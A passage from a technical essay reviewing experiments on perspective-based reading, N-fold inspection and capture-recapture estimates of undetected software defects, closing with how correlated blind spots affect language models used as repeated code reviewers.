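The tester's procedure is to make up one or more tests for each requirement, using whatever approach to testing the reader normally uses. The tests should show whether the finished system meets the requirement. Meanwhile, the reader considers five questions, paraphrased here:

1. Is there enough information to know what to test and what counts as a pass?
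2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test produce the right value in the right units?
4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that affect the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the reader knows about this kind of system?

Suppose the specification for a cash machine includes this requirement (another invented example):

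> When a customer requests an amount no greater than the account balance, the machine subtracts the amount from the balance and dispenses the cash.

The tester starts with a customer who has 300 euros and requests 100. The expected result is 100 euros in cash and a new balance of 200. The result is also clear for a request of 300 euros, but not for one of 320. The tester finds another requirement that covers refusals, so has not found an omission yet.

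The question about other interpretations is more productive. One programmer might subtract the money before dispensing the cash, and another might subtract it afterwards. Both versions pass the tests so far, because the order makes no difference if both steps succeed. To tell the versions apart, the tester needs a case in which one step fails, such as the notes jamming after the machine has subtracted 100 euros. The tester now has a starting situation and an action but no expected result, because the specification has no rule for what happens to the customer's money when the machine fails to dispense the cash.

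The procedure doesn't guarantee this discovery, because somebody still has to think of the event, as with the missing-functionality scenario in defect-based reading. A reader could decide that the requirement has only one sensible interpretation and move on. A tester who normally tests only successful withdrawals would still be following the instructions if they wrote only those tests.

The other two readers could find the same gap. The designer has to connect the cash dispenser to the account system, and may notice that no message reports whether the cash came out. The user, who is writing a manual, will probably want a page on what to do if no cash appears. A team therefore has three chances to find this omission, but the overlap raises doubts about whether different perspectives find different defects.

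### The NASA experiment

Basili and colleagues tested PBR on software developers from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve volunteers took part in a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. On the first day, each developer read two specifications with the technique they normally used at NASA, which relied on a list of concerns accumulated over the years. Two days later, each developer learned one of the three perspectives and used it to read two more specifications.

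Two of the documents were generic and described a cash machine and a parking garage. The other two described flight software of the kind the developers worked on. The researchers seeded 29 defects in the cash-machine specification, 27 in the parking-garage one and 15 in each flight document. Half the developers read one document of each pair with their usual technique and the other with PBR, and the rest did the reverse.

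Everyone worked alone. Afterwards, the researchers formed every possible PBR team with one reader from each perspective, and every possible team of three who had used the usual technique. A team found a defect if any member had found it. These were the average detection rates:

| Run | Documents | Usual technique | PBR | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 pilot | Generic | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994 pilot | Flight software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
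| 1995 | Generic | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995 | Flight software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

An ordinary significance test would be misleading because each reader belongs to many of the simulated teams. The researchers instead swapped readers between the two halves of the experiment in every possible way, mixing PBR readings with ordinary ones, and recalculated PBR's advantage each time. If PBR made no difference, the real grouping would be equally likely to have any rank. For the generic documents in 1995, the real grouping had the second-largest advantage of 3,003 groupings, so p is 2 ÷ 3,003, or about 0.0007.

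The results favour perspective-based reading, but the reading technique mattered much less than the conditions. After the pilot, the researchers shortened the flight documents, added training before each reading and moved the developers from their desks to a classroom. The detection rate for flight documents with the usual technique then rose from 30 to 79 percent, whereas the techniques differed from each other by at most 14 points.

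Individual readers also found more defects with PBR on the generic documents in 1995 (32 percent versus 25 percent, p = 0.002). The other three individual comparisons were not significant. Individuals improved by 30 percent and simulated teams by 29 percent, which gives little sign of an extra benefit from combining perspectives. That benefit is expected because PBR has team members look for different defects. However, teams have less room to improve because they already find more.

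### Order, fatigue and simulated teams

The main weakness of the NASA experiment is that everyone used PBR second. Basili and colleagues chose this order so that PBR wouldn't influence the ordinary readings. They had no control group that read normally on both days, partly because they wanted every volunteer to receive the training, so they couldn't separate the effect of PBR from that of practice. Practice had no significant effect in the student experiment on defect-based reading, but that experiment used different readers and documents.

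Fatigue may also have contributed. The developers read the generic document in the afternoon on the first day, after a flight document, and in the morning on the second day. Any afternoon tiredness would therefore have made PBR look better on the generic documents and worse on the flight documents. Consistent with this, the largest gain was on the generic documents.

The simulated teams are a smaller problem, since meetings had little net effect on the number of defects in the defect-based experiments.

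Some readers didn't follow the PBR procedure, which would make PBR look less effective than it is. One developer said, "I reverted to what I normally do." According to Basili and colleagues, experienced developers were more likely to fall back on their usual technique, especially with the familiar flight documents. Stricter instructions may not solve this. In a Trondheim experiment described by Regnell and colleagues, 48 people used either the NASA version of PBR or one with more detailed instructions. Readers with the detailed version took significantly longer and didn't find significantly more defects.

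### PBR against checklists at Bosch

*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports a better-designed comparison, carried out in 1998 with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. It had three runs of 20 developers each. Every developer read one module of C code with PBR and another with a checklist. Half used PBR first and half the checklist, so practice couldn't consistently favour either technique.

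The developers worked in teams of two, and PBR gave each member a different task:

- The **code analyst** worked out what each function did, wrote a description and compared it with the specification.
- The **tester** made up test cases, traced them through the code by hand and compared the results with the specification.

The modules had 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 known defects each. An experienced developer, in some cases the module's author, had planted defects of the kind that testing usually finds.

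Teams using perspective-based reading (PBR) found more defects in all three runs (p = 0.007, 0.10 and 0.02). The mean effect size was 1.08, which is large by the usual standards. The effect sizes and standard deviations imply that PBR teams' detection rates were higher by roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. PBR teams also spent less time per defect.

However, PBR may have done better partly because the checklist didn't make readers consult the specification. Readers could answer its 27 general questions about C from the code alone, such as whether the code declares all variables before using them and whether array indices stay within bounds. Both PBR tasks required readers to compare the code with the specification, which is how a reader finds a coding omission. The checklist readers also had the specification, and a checklist that made them tick off each specified behaviour might have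 removed much of PBR's advantage. This distinction also matters for agent-written diffs, because the Bosch study is the closest of the PBR experiments to an ordinary code review.

PBR also did well on design diagrams. In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (1999), Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues had 18 practitioners inspect diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. PBR teams found an average of 58 percent of the defects, 41 percent more than the checklist teams, so the checklist teams must have found a little over 40 percent.

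### Whether the perspectives find different defects

Regnell and colleagues tested the assumption behind PBR directly. They gave 30 master's students at Lund University either the cash-machine or the parking-garage specification and assigned ten students to each perspective. The users wrote use cases, the designers modelled the system's structure, and the testers divided possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike.

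Readers using different perspectives didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found, in total or per hour. They also didn't differ significantly in which defects they found (p = 0.65 for the cash machine and 0.91 for the garage). In each document, the students found 24 different defects between them, and readers from all three perspectives found 10 of the 24. Regnell and colleagues conclude that a team with several perspectives may find no more defects than a team with only one.

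They also ran a simulation to check that their test could have detected a difference, but it overstated the test's power because it had ten readers per perspective for each document, while the real experiment had five. Even with ten, the test reliably detected only large differences. The students found about 25 percent of the defects on average. For a gap of 30 percentage points at that average, readers would have to find 45 percent of the defects suited to their perspective and only 15 percent of the others. The real test might easily have missed smaller differences, which could still be useful in practice.

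The Lund experiment also had no checklist or ad hoc readers, so it can help explain why PBR might work but can't show whether it does. Perhaps having to build something makes people read more carefully, whatever they build. This would explain why NASA's individual readers improved about as much as its teams.

*PBR vs. checklist* (2006) describes an experiment on N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document separately. PBR was significantly more effective than a checklist, and the findings of PBR teams overlapped less. This does not necessarily contradict the Lund result, because the Lund researchers compared perspectives with one another, not with checklist readers. People who all answer the same questions are likely to find the same defects, so PBR readers' findings could overlap less than those of checklist readers even if no perspective works best for any particular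 kind of defect.

### The Osaka experiment

In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues got the clearest result against perspective-based reading (PBR). At Osaka University in 2001, 59 third-year students inspected UML diagrams of either a seminar-booking system or a hospital system, each with 15 seeded defects. The 38 PBR readers detected an average of 69 percent of the defects, and the 21 checklist readers detected 70 percent.

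These percentages are similar, but the study's other figures imply that PBR readers found only about half as many defects as checklist readers. PBR readers spent an average of 51 minutes and needed about 10 minutes per defect, so they typically found about five of the 15 defects, or a third. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes and needed about 6 minutes per defect, so they found about ten. The 69 percent must therefore be a share of the defects in the diagrams that each PBR reader had to inspect, whereas checklist readers had to inspect all the diagrams.

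Simulated teams of three did much better with checklists than with perspective-based reading (PBR), because all three checklist readers had inspected every diagram, while some diagrams had only one PBR reader. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues compared groups of teams in every possible combination, and the checklist groups did better in 98 percent of the comparisons for the seminar system and in nearly all of them for the hospital system.

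The experiment is therefore weak evidence against building products from a document and better evidence against giving each reviewer only part of the material. PBR doesn't require dividing the material, since the NASA developers each read a whole specification. A project might still divide it to save time, but fewer people would have a chance to notice each defect.

### What the experiments show together

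In Brazil, 36 undergraduates at two universities used a checklist on one day and perspective-based reading (PBR) on a later day. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004) report in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* that individuals found 11.7 percent of the defects with the checklist and 13.8 percent with PBR. The difference between the techniques was not significant for individuals (p = 0.14) or for simulated teams at either university (p = 0.33 and 0.14).

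Regnell and colleagues summarise two further experiments, at Kaiserslautern in 1997 and Maryland in 1998. Both used the cash-machine and parking-garage specifications and compared PBR with ad hoc reading. With these included, the results are:

| Experiment | Document | Compared with | Did PBR find more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Requirements | Usual technique | Yes, except on flight software in the pilot |
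| Kaiserslautern | Requirements | Ad hoc | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | Requirements | Ad hoc | Yes |
| N-fold, 2006 | Requirements | Checklist | Yes |
| Brazil | Requirements | Checklist | No significant difference |
| Bosch | C code | Checklist | Yes |
| Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues | UML design | Checklist | Yes |
| Osaka | UML design | Checklist | No, checklist teams found more |

The case for perspective-based reading (PBR) over unguided reading looks fairly strong, at least for people without much experience. In the 1998 Maryland experiment, readers with low or medium experience found significantly more defects with PBR, but highly experienced readers did not. PBR readers, however, found fewer defects per hour than unguided readers.

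Reviewers disagree about what this research shows. Lahtinen (2012), in *Application of the perspective-based reading technique in the nuclear I&C context*, states that most results favour PBR over simpler techniques. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the experiments statistically and found no clear benefit for teams. On requirements documents, PBR teams were more effective than ad hoc teams but less effective than checklist teams. The two requirements experiments in the table that used checklists did not find them more effective than PBR, so the result presumably depends on other experiments. Checklists also did better than both ad hoc reading and PBR in a comparison of 31 sets of inspection data cited by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues.

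Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, and the table is consistent with this. Oliver Laitenberger or Forrest Shull, who both worked on the NASA experiment, helped write up each of the Kaiserslautern, Maryland, Bosch and UML experiments, which favoured PBR. The Osaka researchers had no part in the NASA experiment and got the opposite result. However, Shull and Basili also co-wrote the Brazilian report, which found no significant difference. People who know a technique well may also teach it better, which would produce the same pattern without any bias in the analysis.

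The quality of the checklist probably also matters. Checklists had no advantage over ad hoc reading in the experiments on defect-based reading, yet they should easily beat it if they beat perspective-based reading (PBR) and PBR beats ad hoc reading. A single average for all checklists is therefore not very informative.

### Results by class of defect

Few of these experiments can show whether PBR helps with omissions in particular. Basili and colleagues give no results by defect class. They mention that a project with many omissions might want more people reading from the user's perspective if that perspective proved best at exposing them, but they didn't test this.

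Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich saw no pattern in the types of defect that PBR readers missed at Bosch. But only three defects across all six modules escaped every PBR reader, which is too few for a pattern to appear.

The Brazilian replications have the most useful data. Fabbri and colleagues count how often readers found defects of each type in the cash-machine and parking-garage specifications, which had 69 known defects. Eighteen students read each document with each technique, so the 26 omissions gave each technique 468 chances for a reader to find one. Combining both documents and both universities gives these detection rates:

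| Class of defect | Number of defects | Checklist | PBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 26 | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Ambiguous information | 12 | 8.8% | 14.8% |
| Inconsistent information | 14 | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Incorrect fact | 10 | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| Extraneous information | 2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 5 | 0% | 1.1% |
| All except omissions | 43 | 14.1% | 14.6% |

Readers using perspective-based reading (PBR) found omissions 57 times, compared with 34 times for checklist readers. They found all other defects 113 times, compared with 109 for checklist readers. Omissions therefore account for 23 of the 27 extra findings with PBR.

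PBR's advantage on omissions also appeared in both documents at both universities, and results for the other defect classes were less consistent. For ambiguous information, PBR did better on the cash machine document and worse on the garage document. For inconsistent information, it did worse overall, possibly because building a product keeps a reader's attention on one requirement at a time. One of the tester's questions is about contradictions, but it doesn't seem to have made up for this.

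Practice probably does not explain the gain on omissions. The students always used PBR second, as at NASA, but practice should also have helped them find other defects, and their results on those hardly changed. Chance is harder to rule out. If all the readings were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time, but each student contributed many readings, and some omissions were much easier to find than others. Fabbri and colleagues call their results by defect type inconclusive, which is reasonable given that they studied 36 students.

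The Osaka results hint at the opposite for designs. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues grouped omissions and extraneous information as "syntactic defects" and repeated their team comparisons without them. For the hospital system, the share of comparisons in which checklist teams were significantly better fell from 71 percent to less than 1 percent, so much of the checklist's advantage there may have come from omissions, extraneous information or both. For the seminar system, the share fell only from 14 to 12 percent. This is weak evidence about PBR itself, because removing some of only 15 defects makes any difference harder to detect, and the PBR readers hadn't seen all the diagrams.

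No perspective seems particularly suited to finding omissions. In the Brazilian data, designers found omissions 20 times, testers 19 times and users 18 times, which does not support adding user readers to find them. Regnell and colleagues report that detection rates in the Kaiserslautern experiment also did not differ significantly between perspectives for any of five defect classes.

PBR also didn't increase the number of different omissions that the Brazilian students found. As a group, the checklist readers found 15 of the 26 omissions, and the PBR readers also found 15. PBR made a reader more likely to notice a given omission, but none of the 18 people who read the document with PBR noticed the other 11.

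## Repeated inspections and estimates of what was missed

One more reader might have found some of the 11 omissions that all the PBR readers in Brazil missed. In N-fold inspection, whole teams repeat the inspection independently, and a moderator merges their lists. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between such lists to estimate how many defects nobody found. Extra teams find more defects, including omissions, but the capture-recapture estimate tends to be much too low when many defects are hard to see.

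### Nine teams and one specification

Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed the method for requirements documents in *N-Fold inspection* and tried it in a pilot study. According to *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, the pilot used a 22-page specification for a railway traffic control system, with 99 planted faults. Teams of three final-year students had six hours to look for the faults.

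Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, repeated the experiment with nine teams. On average, a single team found 35.1 percent of the planted faults, and the nine teams together found 77.8 percent.

That is a large gain, but it would have been larger if every fault had been equally hard to find. A team that finds 35.1 percent of the faults misses 64.9 percent, so nine independent teams would together miss only 0.649⁹, or 2 percent, but these nine together missed 22 percent. Some faults must have been much harder to find than average, or the teams must have tended to overlook the same things.

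Schneider and colleagues also found that some classes of fault were harder to locate than others. The experiments by Kantorowitz and colleagues give a rough idea of where missing content stands. In one of them, seven teams of three students had 20 minutes to read a two-page specification for a costume shop. It had 18 planted faults, of which 11 were missing functions or missing information and 7 were inconsistencies. If the results number the faults in the same order as the list of planted faults, these were the easiest and the hardest:

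| Fault | Class | Teams that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can cancel orders, but some orders can't be cancelled | Inconsistent | 6 of 7 |
| A report covers three years of customers, but the system deletes them after two | Inconsistent | 6 |
| A list sorts customers by their children's ages, which the system doesn't store | Inconsistent | 5 |
| A list sorts costumes by sex, but some are unisex | Inconsistent | 5 |
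| The contents of an order are undefined | Missing information | 5 |
| The contents of an invoice are undefined | Missing information | 0 |
| There is no online help | Missing functionality | 0 |
| The stock database doesn't separate seasonal items from others | Missing information | 0 |

All three faults that no team found were omissions. This is weak evidence, because 11 of the 18 faults were omissions, and three faults picked at random would all be omissions about a fifth of the time. A two-page specification also may not need to mention online help. More interestingly, five teams noticed that nobody had defined an order, yet none reported the same gap for invoices. Perhaps they thought one report covered both.

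In another run, the instructor forgot to tell the students to look for missing information and functionality. The students found so few omissions that Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded the run. The run had no proper control group, but it suggests that additional teams help little with finding omissions if nobody tells them to look for any.

### How many teams are worth paying for

Each additional team finds fewer new faults than the one before. Kantorowitz and colleagues model this by assuming that final-year students can never find about a fifth of the faults. For the rest, the chance that a single team finds a fault falls linearly from 90 percent for the easiest to zero for the hardest. In this model, one team finds about 36 percent of the faults, two find 50 percent and three find 58 percent. The ninth team adds about one percentage point.

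The model is useful for planning, but its ceiling is questionable. Kantorowitz and colleagues treated a fault as impossible to find if none of their seven to nine teams found it. If each team has a 10 percent chance of finding an omission, all seven teams will miss it 48 percent of the time, so some of the faults treated as impossible to find were probably just hard to find. The model also predicts that nine teams will find only about 71 percent of faults, but the railway teams found 78 percent.

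Experience made a large difference. Eight teams of first-year students together found 62 percent of the costume-shop faults, while seven teams of final-year students averaged 83 percent.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) point out in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* that N-fold inspection is also expensive. In 88 code inspections at Lucent, they randomly varied team size and whether one or two teams read the code. Neither had a significant effect on the number of defects found per thousand lines. The railway result could still be right, since adding one team is very different from adding eight. Each Lucent inspection also covered different code, and those differences could easily hide a moderate gain.

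### Estimating the total from two reviewers

A project that can't staff nine teams might still want to know whether a second inspection is worthwhile, but most don't try to find out. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) mentions a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything.

Capture-recapture comes from biology. To estimate how many mice live in a field, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them, and catches more on another day. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied the method to inspections in the early 1990s, treating each defect as an animal and each reviewer as a day of trapping.

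Suppose one reviewer finds *n*₁ defects, another finds *n*₂, and *m* defects are on both lists. The other reviewer has found *m* of the first reviewer's *n*₁ defects, a share of *m*/*n*₁. If that reviewer finds the same share of all *N* defects in the document, then *n*₂ = *N* × *m*/*n*₁, which gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Ecologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. For example, if two reviewers find 12 and 10 defects with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. They have found 16 different defects, so about 4 remain:

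| | Reviewer B found it | Reviewer B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **Reviewer A missed it** | 4 | 4 (estimated) |

Reviewer B found half of the defects that A found. The formula assumes that B also found half of those that A missed, so the 4 that only B found imply another 4 that neither found.

With numbers this small, the plain formula can be biased. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

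N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this is 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4. The correction also gives an estimate when the reviewers found no defects in common, in which case the plain formula would divide by zero. That estimate may not be sensible, though. For lists of 12 and 10 defects with no overlap, it is 142.

A single match can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers in the example had 5 defects in common instead of 6, the plain formula would give an estimate of 7 undiscovered defects, and with 7 in common, about 2. Someone therefore has to decide carefully which reports describe the same defect, which is harder for omissions because they have no line number. In the pump specification, one reviewer might write "no rule for start-up" and another "the pump's initial state is undefined". Counting these as two defects reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

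A false positive that only one reviewer reports makes the estimated number of defects too high. Ecologists have a similar problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that errors in reading the genes create "ghost" individuals that nobody catches again, which makes the population look too large.

### Models that let reviewers or defects differ

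The two-reviewer formula allows one reviewer to be better than the other, but assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find every defect. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, describe four models with different assumptions:

| Model | Can reviewers differ in ability? | Can defects differ in difficulty? |
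|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | Yes | No |
| Mh | No | Yes |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

The *t* stands for time, because animals may be easier to catch on some days than on others, and the *h* stands for heterogeneity. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate and Chapman's correction belong to Mt.

The jackknife estimator belongs to Mh. It works out how much shorter the combined list would be without each reviewer in turn. Leaving out a reviewer removes the defects that nobody else found. If there are many of these, another reviewer would probably have added more, so the estimate should be well above the number found. In its simplest form, the estimator is:

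N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) ÷ k

Here *D* is the number of different defects found, *f*₁ is the number that exactly one reviewer found, and *k* is the number of reviewers. In the example, two reviewers found 16 different defects, including 10 that only one reviewer found, so the estimate is 16 + 10 × ½, or 21. More complex versions also use the number of defects that exactly two or three reviewers found.

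With only two reviewers, the jackknife estimate can never exceed one and a half times the number of defects found, so it will be too low if they have missed most of the defects.

### How omissions distort the estimate

Suppose a document has 20 visible defects, which each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding, and 20 omissions, which each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding. Two reviewers work independently. On average, they get these results:

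| | Visible defects | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the document | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Found by both | 7.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Found by at least one | 16.8 | 3.8 | 20.6 |
| Found by neither | 3.2 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

The formula gives 14 × 14 ÷ 7.4, or about 26 defects. The reviewers have found about 21, so the project team will estimate that about 6 remain. In fact 19 remain, and 16 of those are omissions.

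The estimate is too low because the defects that one reviewer finds are a poor sample of all the defects in the document. Of the 14 defects on one reviewer's list, 12 are visible ones, which the other reviewer is also likely to find. The other reviewer therefore seems to have found 53 percent of the defects (7.4 of 14), but has really found 35 percent (14 of 40). The estimate is too low even though neither reviewer has done anything wrong or influenced the other.

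An obvious remedy is to make a separate estimate for each class. Briand and colleagues describe a simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta in which grouping defects this way improved the estimates. With the averages in the table, the method gives the correct total of 20 omissions (2 × 2 ÷ 0.2). But in a real inspection the number of omissions found by both reviewers is a whole number, and there is an 82 percent chance that it is zero. The plain formula therefore usually fails, because it has to divide by zero. If each reviewer has found two omissions and none match, Chapman's correction gives an estimate of 8.

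More reviewers help, but the estimate is still too low. With four reviewers, the simple jackknife gives an average estimate of about 33 defects, which suggests that about 7 remain undetected when about 14 actually do.

Another approach is to plant known defects. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. To estimate only missed omissions, a project could delete ten requirements from a copy of a specification. If reviewers find two of the ten, along with three real omissions, they probably found about a fifth of the omissions, so the specification had about 15 real ones.

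This approach doesn't rely on overlap, but the planted defects have to be as hard to find as the real ones. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others argued that planted defects are much easier to find. Omissions add another problem, because a person can plant one only by deleting a requirement that somebody wrote down. Deleting the single-use rule from the password-reset request would test whether reviewers miss rules like that one, but it would provide little evidence about whether they would think of open sessions.

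### Tests against known totals

Eick and colleagues couldn't check their estimates because nobody knew how many defects their documents contained. They asked the inspectors, who found the estimates plausible. Briand and colleagues used the ordinary readings from the NASA experiment, leaving out those done with PBR. The readings they used covered eight versions of the specifications, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight readers. They formed groups of different sizes from these readers and compared each group's estimate with the known total.

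The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four reviewers no model was accurate enough. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife overall. They also tried to correct the estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, but found this had limits in theory and in practice. The true bias may be worse, since the known totals exclude omissions that nobody noticed.

El-Emam and Laitenberger examined the case of two reviewers with a simulation. Each simulated document had 30 defects, some easy and some hard. A reviewer's chance of finding a defect was the reviewer's ability multiplied by 0.9 for an easy defect or 0.1 for a hard one. These are the median errors with Chapman's correction for two pairs of reviewers:

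| Defects | Both reviewers good (ability 0.8) | Both reviewers average (ability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 0% | −3% |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | −27% | −33% |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | −53% | −57% |
| 30 hard | −73% | −85% |

The estimates are excellent for easy defects and get worse as the share of hard ones rises. With 30 hard defects and average reviewers, the uncorrected formula produced no estimate in 924 of 1,000 simulated inspections. Chapman's correction always produced one, but the median estimate was only 4 or 5 defects.

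El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's correction for two reviewers, whereas Briand and colleagues consider two reviewers too few. El-Emam and Laitenberger were judging the decision to reinspect rather than the accuracy of the estimate. A manager often needs to know only whether to inspect the document again, and a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose the rule is to reinspect unless the reviewers have found at least 57 percent of the defects, about the average for code inspections. If they have found 20 of 30 defects but the estimated total is 24, the estimate is 20 percent too low, but the document passes with either total.

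This defence doesn't work for the document with 20 omissions. The reviewers found 51 percent of its defects, so it should fail. The estimated figure is 78 percent, so it would pass even if the manager required 70 percent.

Asking inspectors to guess what share of the defects they found may work surprisingly well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of these guesses was zero. Individual guesses can still be far off, and it seems unlikely that people can guess how many omissions they never thought of.

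### Reviewers with different jobs

Specialised reading roles distort the overlap in the opposite direction. Suppose a document has 20 wrong data types and 20 missing functions. One reviewer looks mainly for wrong data types and has a 0.6 probability of finding each one, but only a 0.1 probability of finding each missing function. The other looks mainly for missing functions, with the probabilities reversed. Each still finds 14 defects on average, but they have an average of only 2.4 in common. The formula gives 14 × 14 ÷ 2.4, or about 82 defects, which is about twice the real number, 40.

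Even Mth doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that a better reviewer is better at finding every defect, so Briand and colleagues excluded the PBR readings from their test. They mention an extension by Ebrahimi that allows for reviewers who specialise or work together, but they didn't test it.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the roles change what reviewers find. Regnell and colleagues found no significant difference between the defects detected by PBR reviewers reading as users, designers and testers, so PBR may distort the estimate only slightly. Defect-based reading probably distorts it more, because its readers were better at finding the class of defect their scenario targeted. Giving each reviewer different pages would distort it even more.

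Reviewers can also find few of the same defects when they have no assigned roles. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture on their inspections at Lucent but abandoned it, partly because inspectors often found completely different sets of defects.

If a team has both specialised roles and many hard-to-find omissions, the roles raise the estimate and the omissions lower it. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the lists whether they had.

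### Language models as repeated reviewers

Running a language model several times on the same change is a cheap form of N-fold inspection. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work by Zeng and colleagues on 1,000 pull requests, in which combining several model reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67 percent. But the value of each extra review, and of any estimate of missed defects based on overlapping findings, depends on whether the reviews miss the same defects.

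In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) took 30 pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model plant five errors in each, one of which was missing functionality. Claude then reviewed each piece in a new session, as did GPT-5.4, a model from another developer. Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, for a combined total of 85.

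Song didn't apply capture-recapture, but its formula gives an estimate of about 102 errors in total (56 × 64 ÷ 35), which would leave 17 undiscovered. The models had in fact missed 65. If the models had found errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common instead of 35.

Two unrelated reviewers would also have a large overlap if some errors were much easier to find than others, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the models find errors in similar ways. The errors did differ in difficulty, as the models found at most about a fifth of the missing functionality but between a third and 58 percent of the factual errors. Part of the overlap could also come from the automatic scoring, which could credit a review for pointing to the right line even if it described the wrong problem. Models newer than these, which date from early 2026, would probably find more errors, but the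 formula would still fail if the errors they missed were mostly the hard ones.

Song also measured what share of the errors found by a pair of reviews were found by both. The share was 52 to 62 percent for two reviews by the same model, and 37 to 46 percent on average when one review was by Claude and the other by another developer's model. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware code reviews, likewise recommends combining different models rather than running one model repeatedly.

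Different models can still make the same mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that tested more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, since two models guessing among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. But the more accurate models made more strongly correlated errors, which suggests the problem may not disappear as models improve.

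### When the reviewer resembles the author

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent has the same blind spots, so the chance that both miss a defect approaches the chance that a single one misses it. Without an outside specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. If an agent overlooks open sessions when it writes a password reset, another copy may well overlook them when it reviews the change.

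Song's results don't support the strongest version of this argument. On code, Claude reviewing its own work had a slightly higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 (40.7 versus 37.2 percent). Giving GPT-5.4 the original request also barely changed its overall score. But this test is indirect because Claude had planted the errors, and a model can presumably recognise many errors it would know how to plant. A fairer test would use requirements the model had overlooked by itself.

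A model's misses can also cluster by type. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found all the reference flaws that let an attacker inject commands, but only 8 percent of those involving resource limits. It found none of the cross-site request forgeries, in which a site fails to check that a request came from one of its own pages. The reference list came from Snyk's own scanner, so some of the apparent misses may have been the scanner's false alarms. Still, if a model finds the same ten flaws on every run and always misses another ten, the formula gives a total of 10 × 10 ÷ 10 = 10, and the review looks complete even though it missed half the flaws.

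Pairing a model with a person can cause the opposite error. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of reviews of research papers, describes a paper in which human reviewers and a language model found almost entirely different valid flaws. The people concentrated on the experiments, while the model often questioned the method's limits. Together they found more flaws than either did alone, but with so little overlap the formula would give an enormous total, or no total if there were no overlap.

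### Estimates for model reviewers

Few people have tried capture-recapture on model reviewers. *Context Engineering* (2026) uses the two-reviewer formula to interpret its results after the fact, which doesn't test the formula. In its most extreme example, a tool that builds documents finds almost none of the errors in them and an auditing tool finds almost all. Both tools would then find too few of the same errors to give a useful estimate. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites two other attempts. One estimates how complete a model's security audit is, treating each set of audit instructions as a separate reviewer. The other uses model judges to count labelling errors, and its estimates were too uncertain to improve on a simple count.

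Theodoro's own experiments concern the related problem of estimating how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from every log. In one simulation, when all actions were equally likely to go unrecorded, the 95 percent interval contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. Theodoro then made losses a fifth more common among actions that one of the records could never show. The interval now contained the true number only 19 percent of the time but was barely wider, so nothing in the result revealed the problem. Omissions have much the same effect on reviews, because the defects one reviewer misses are the ones the other is also likely to miss.

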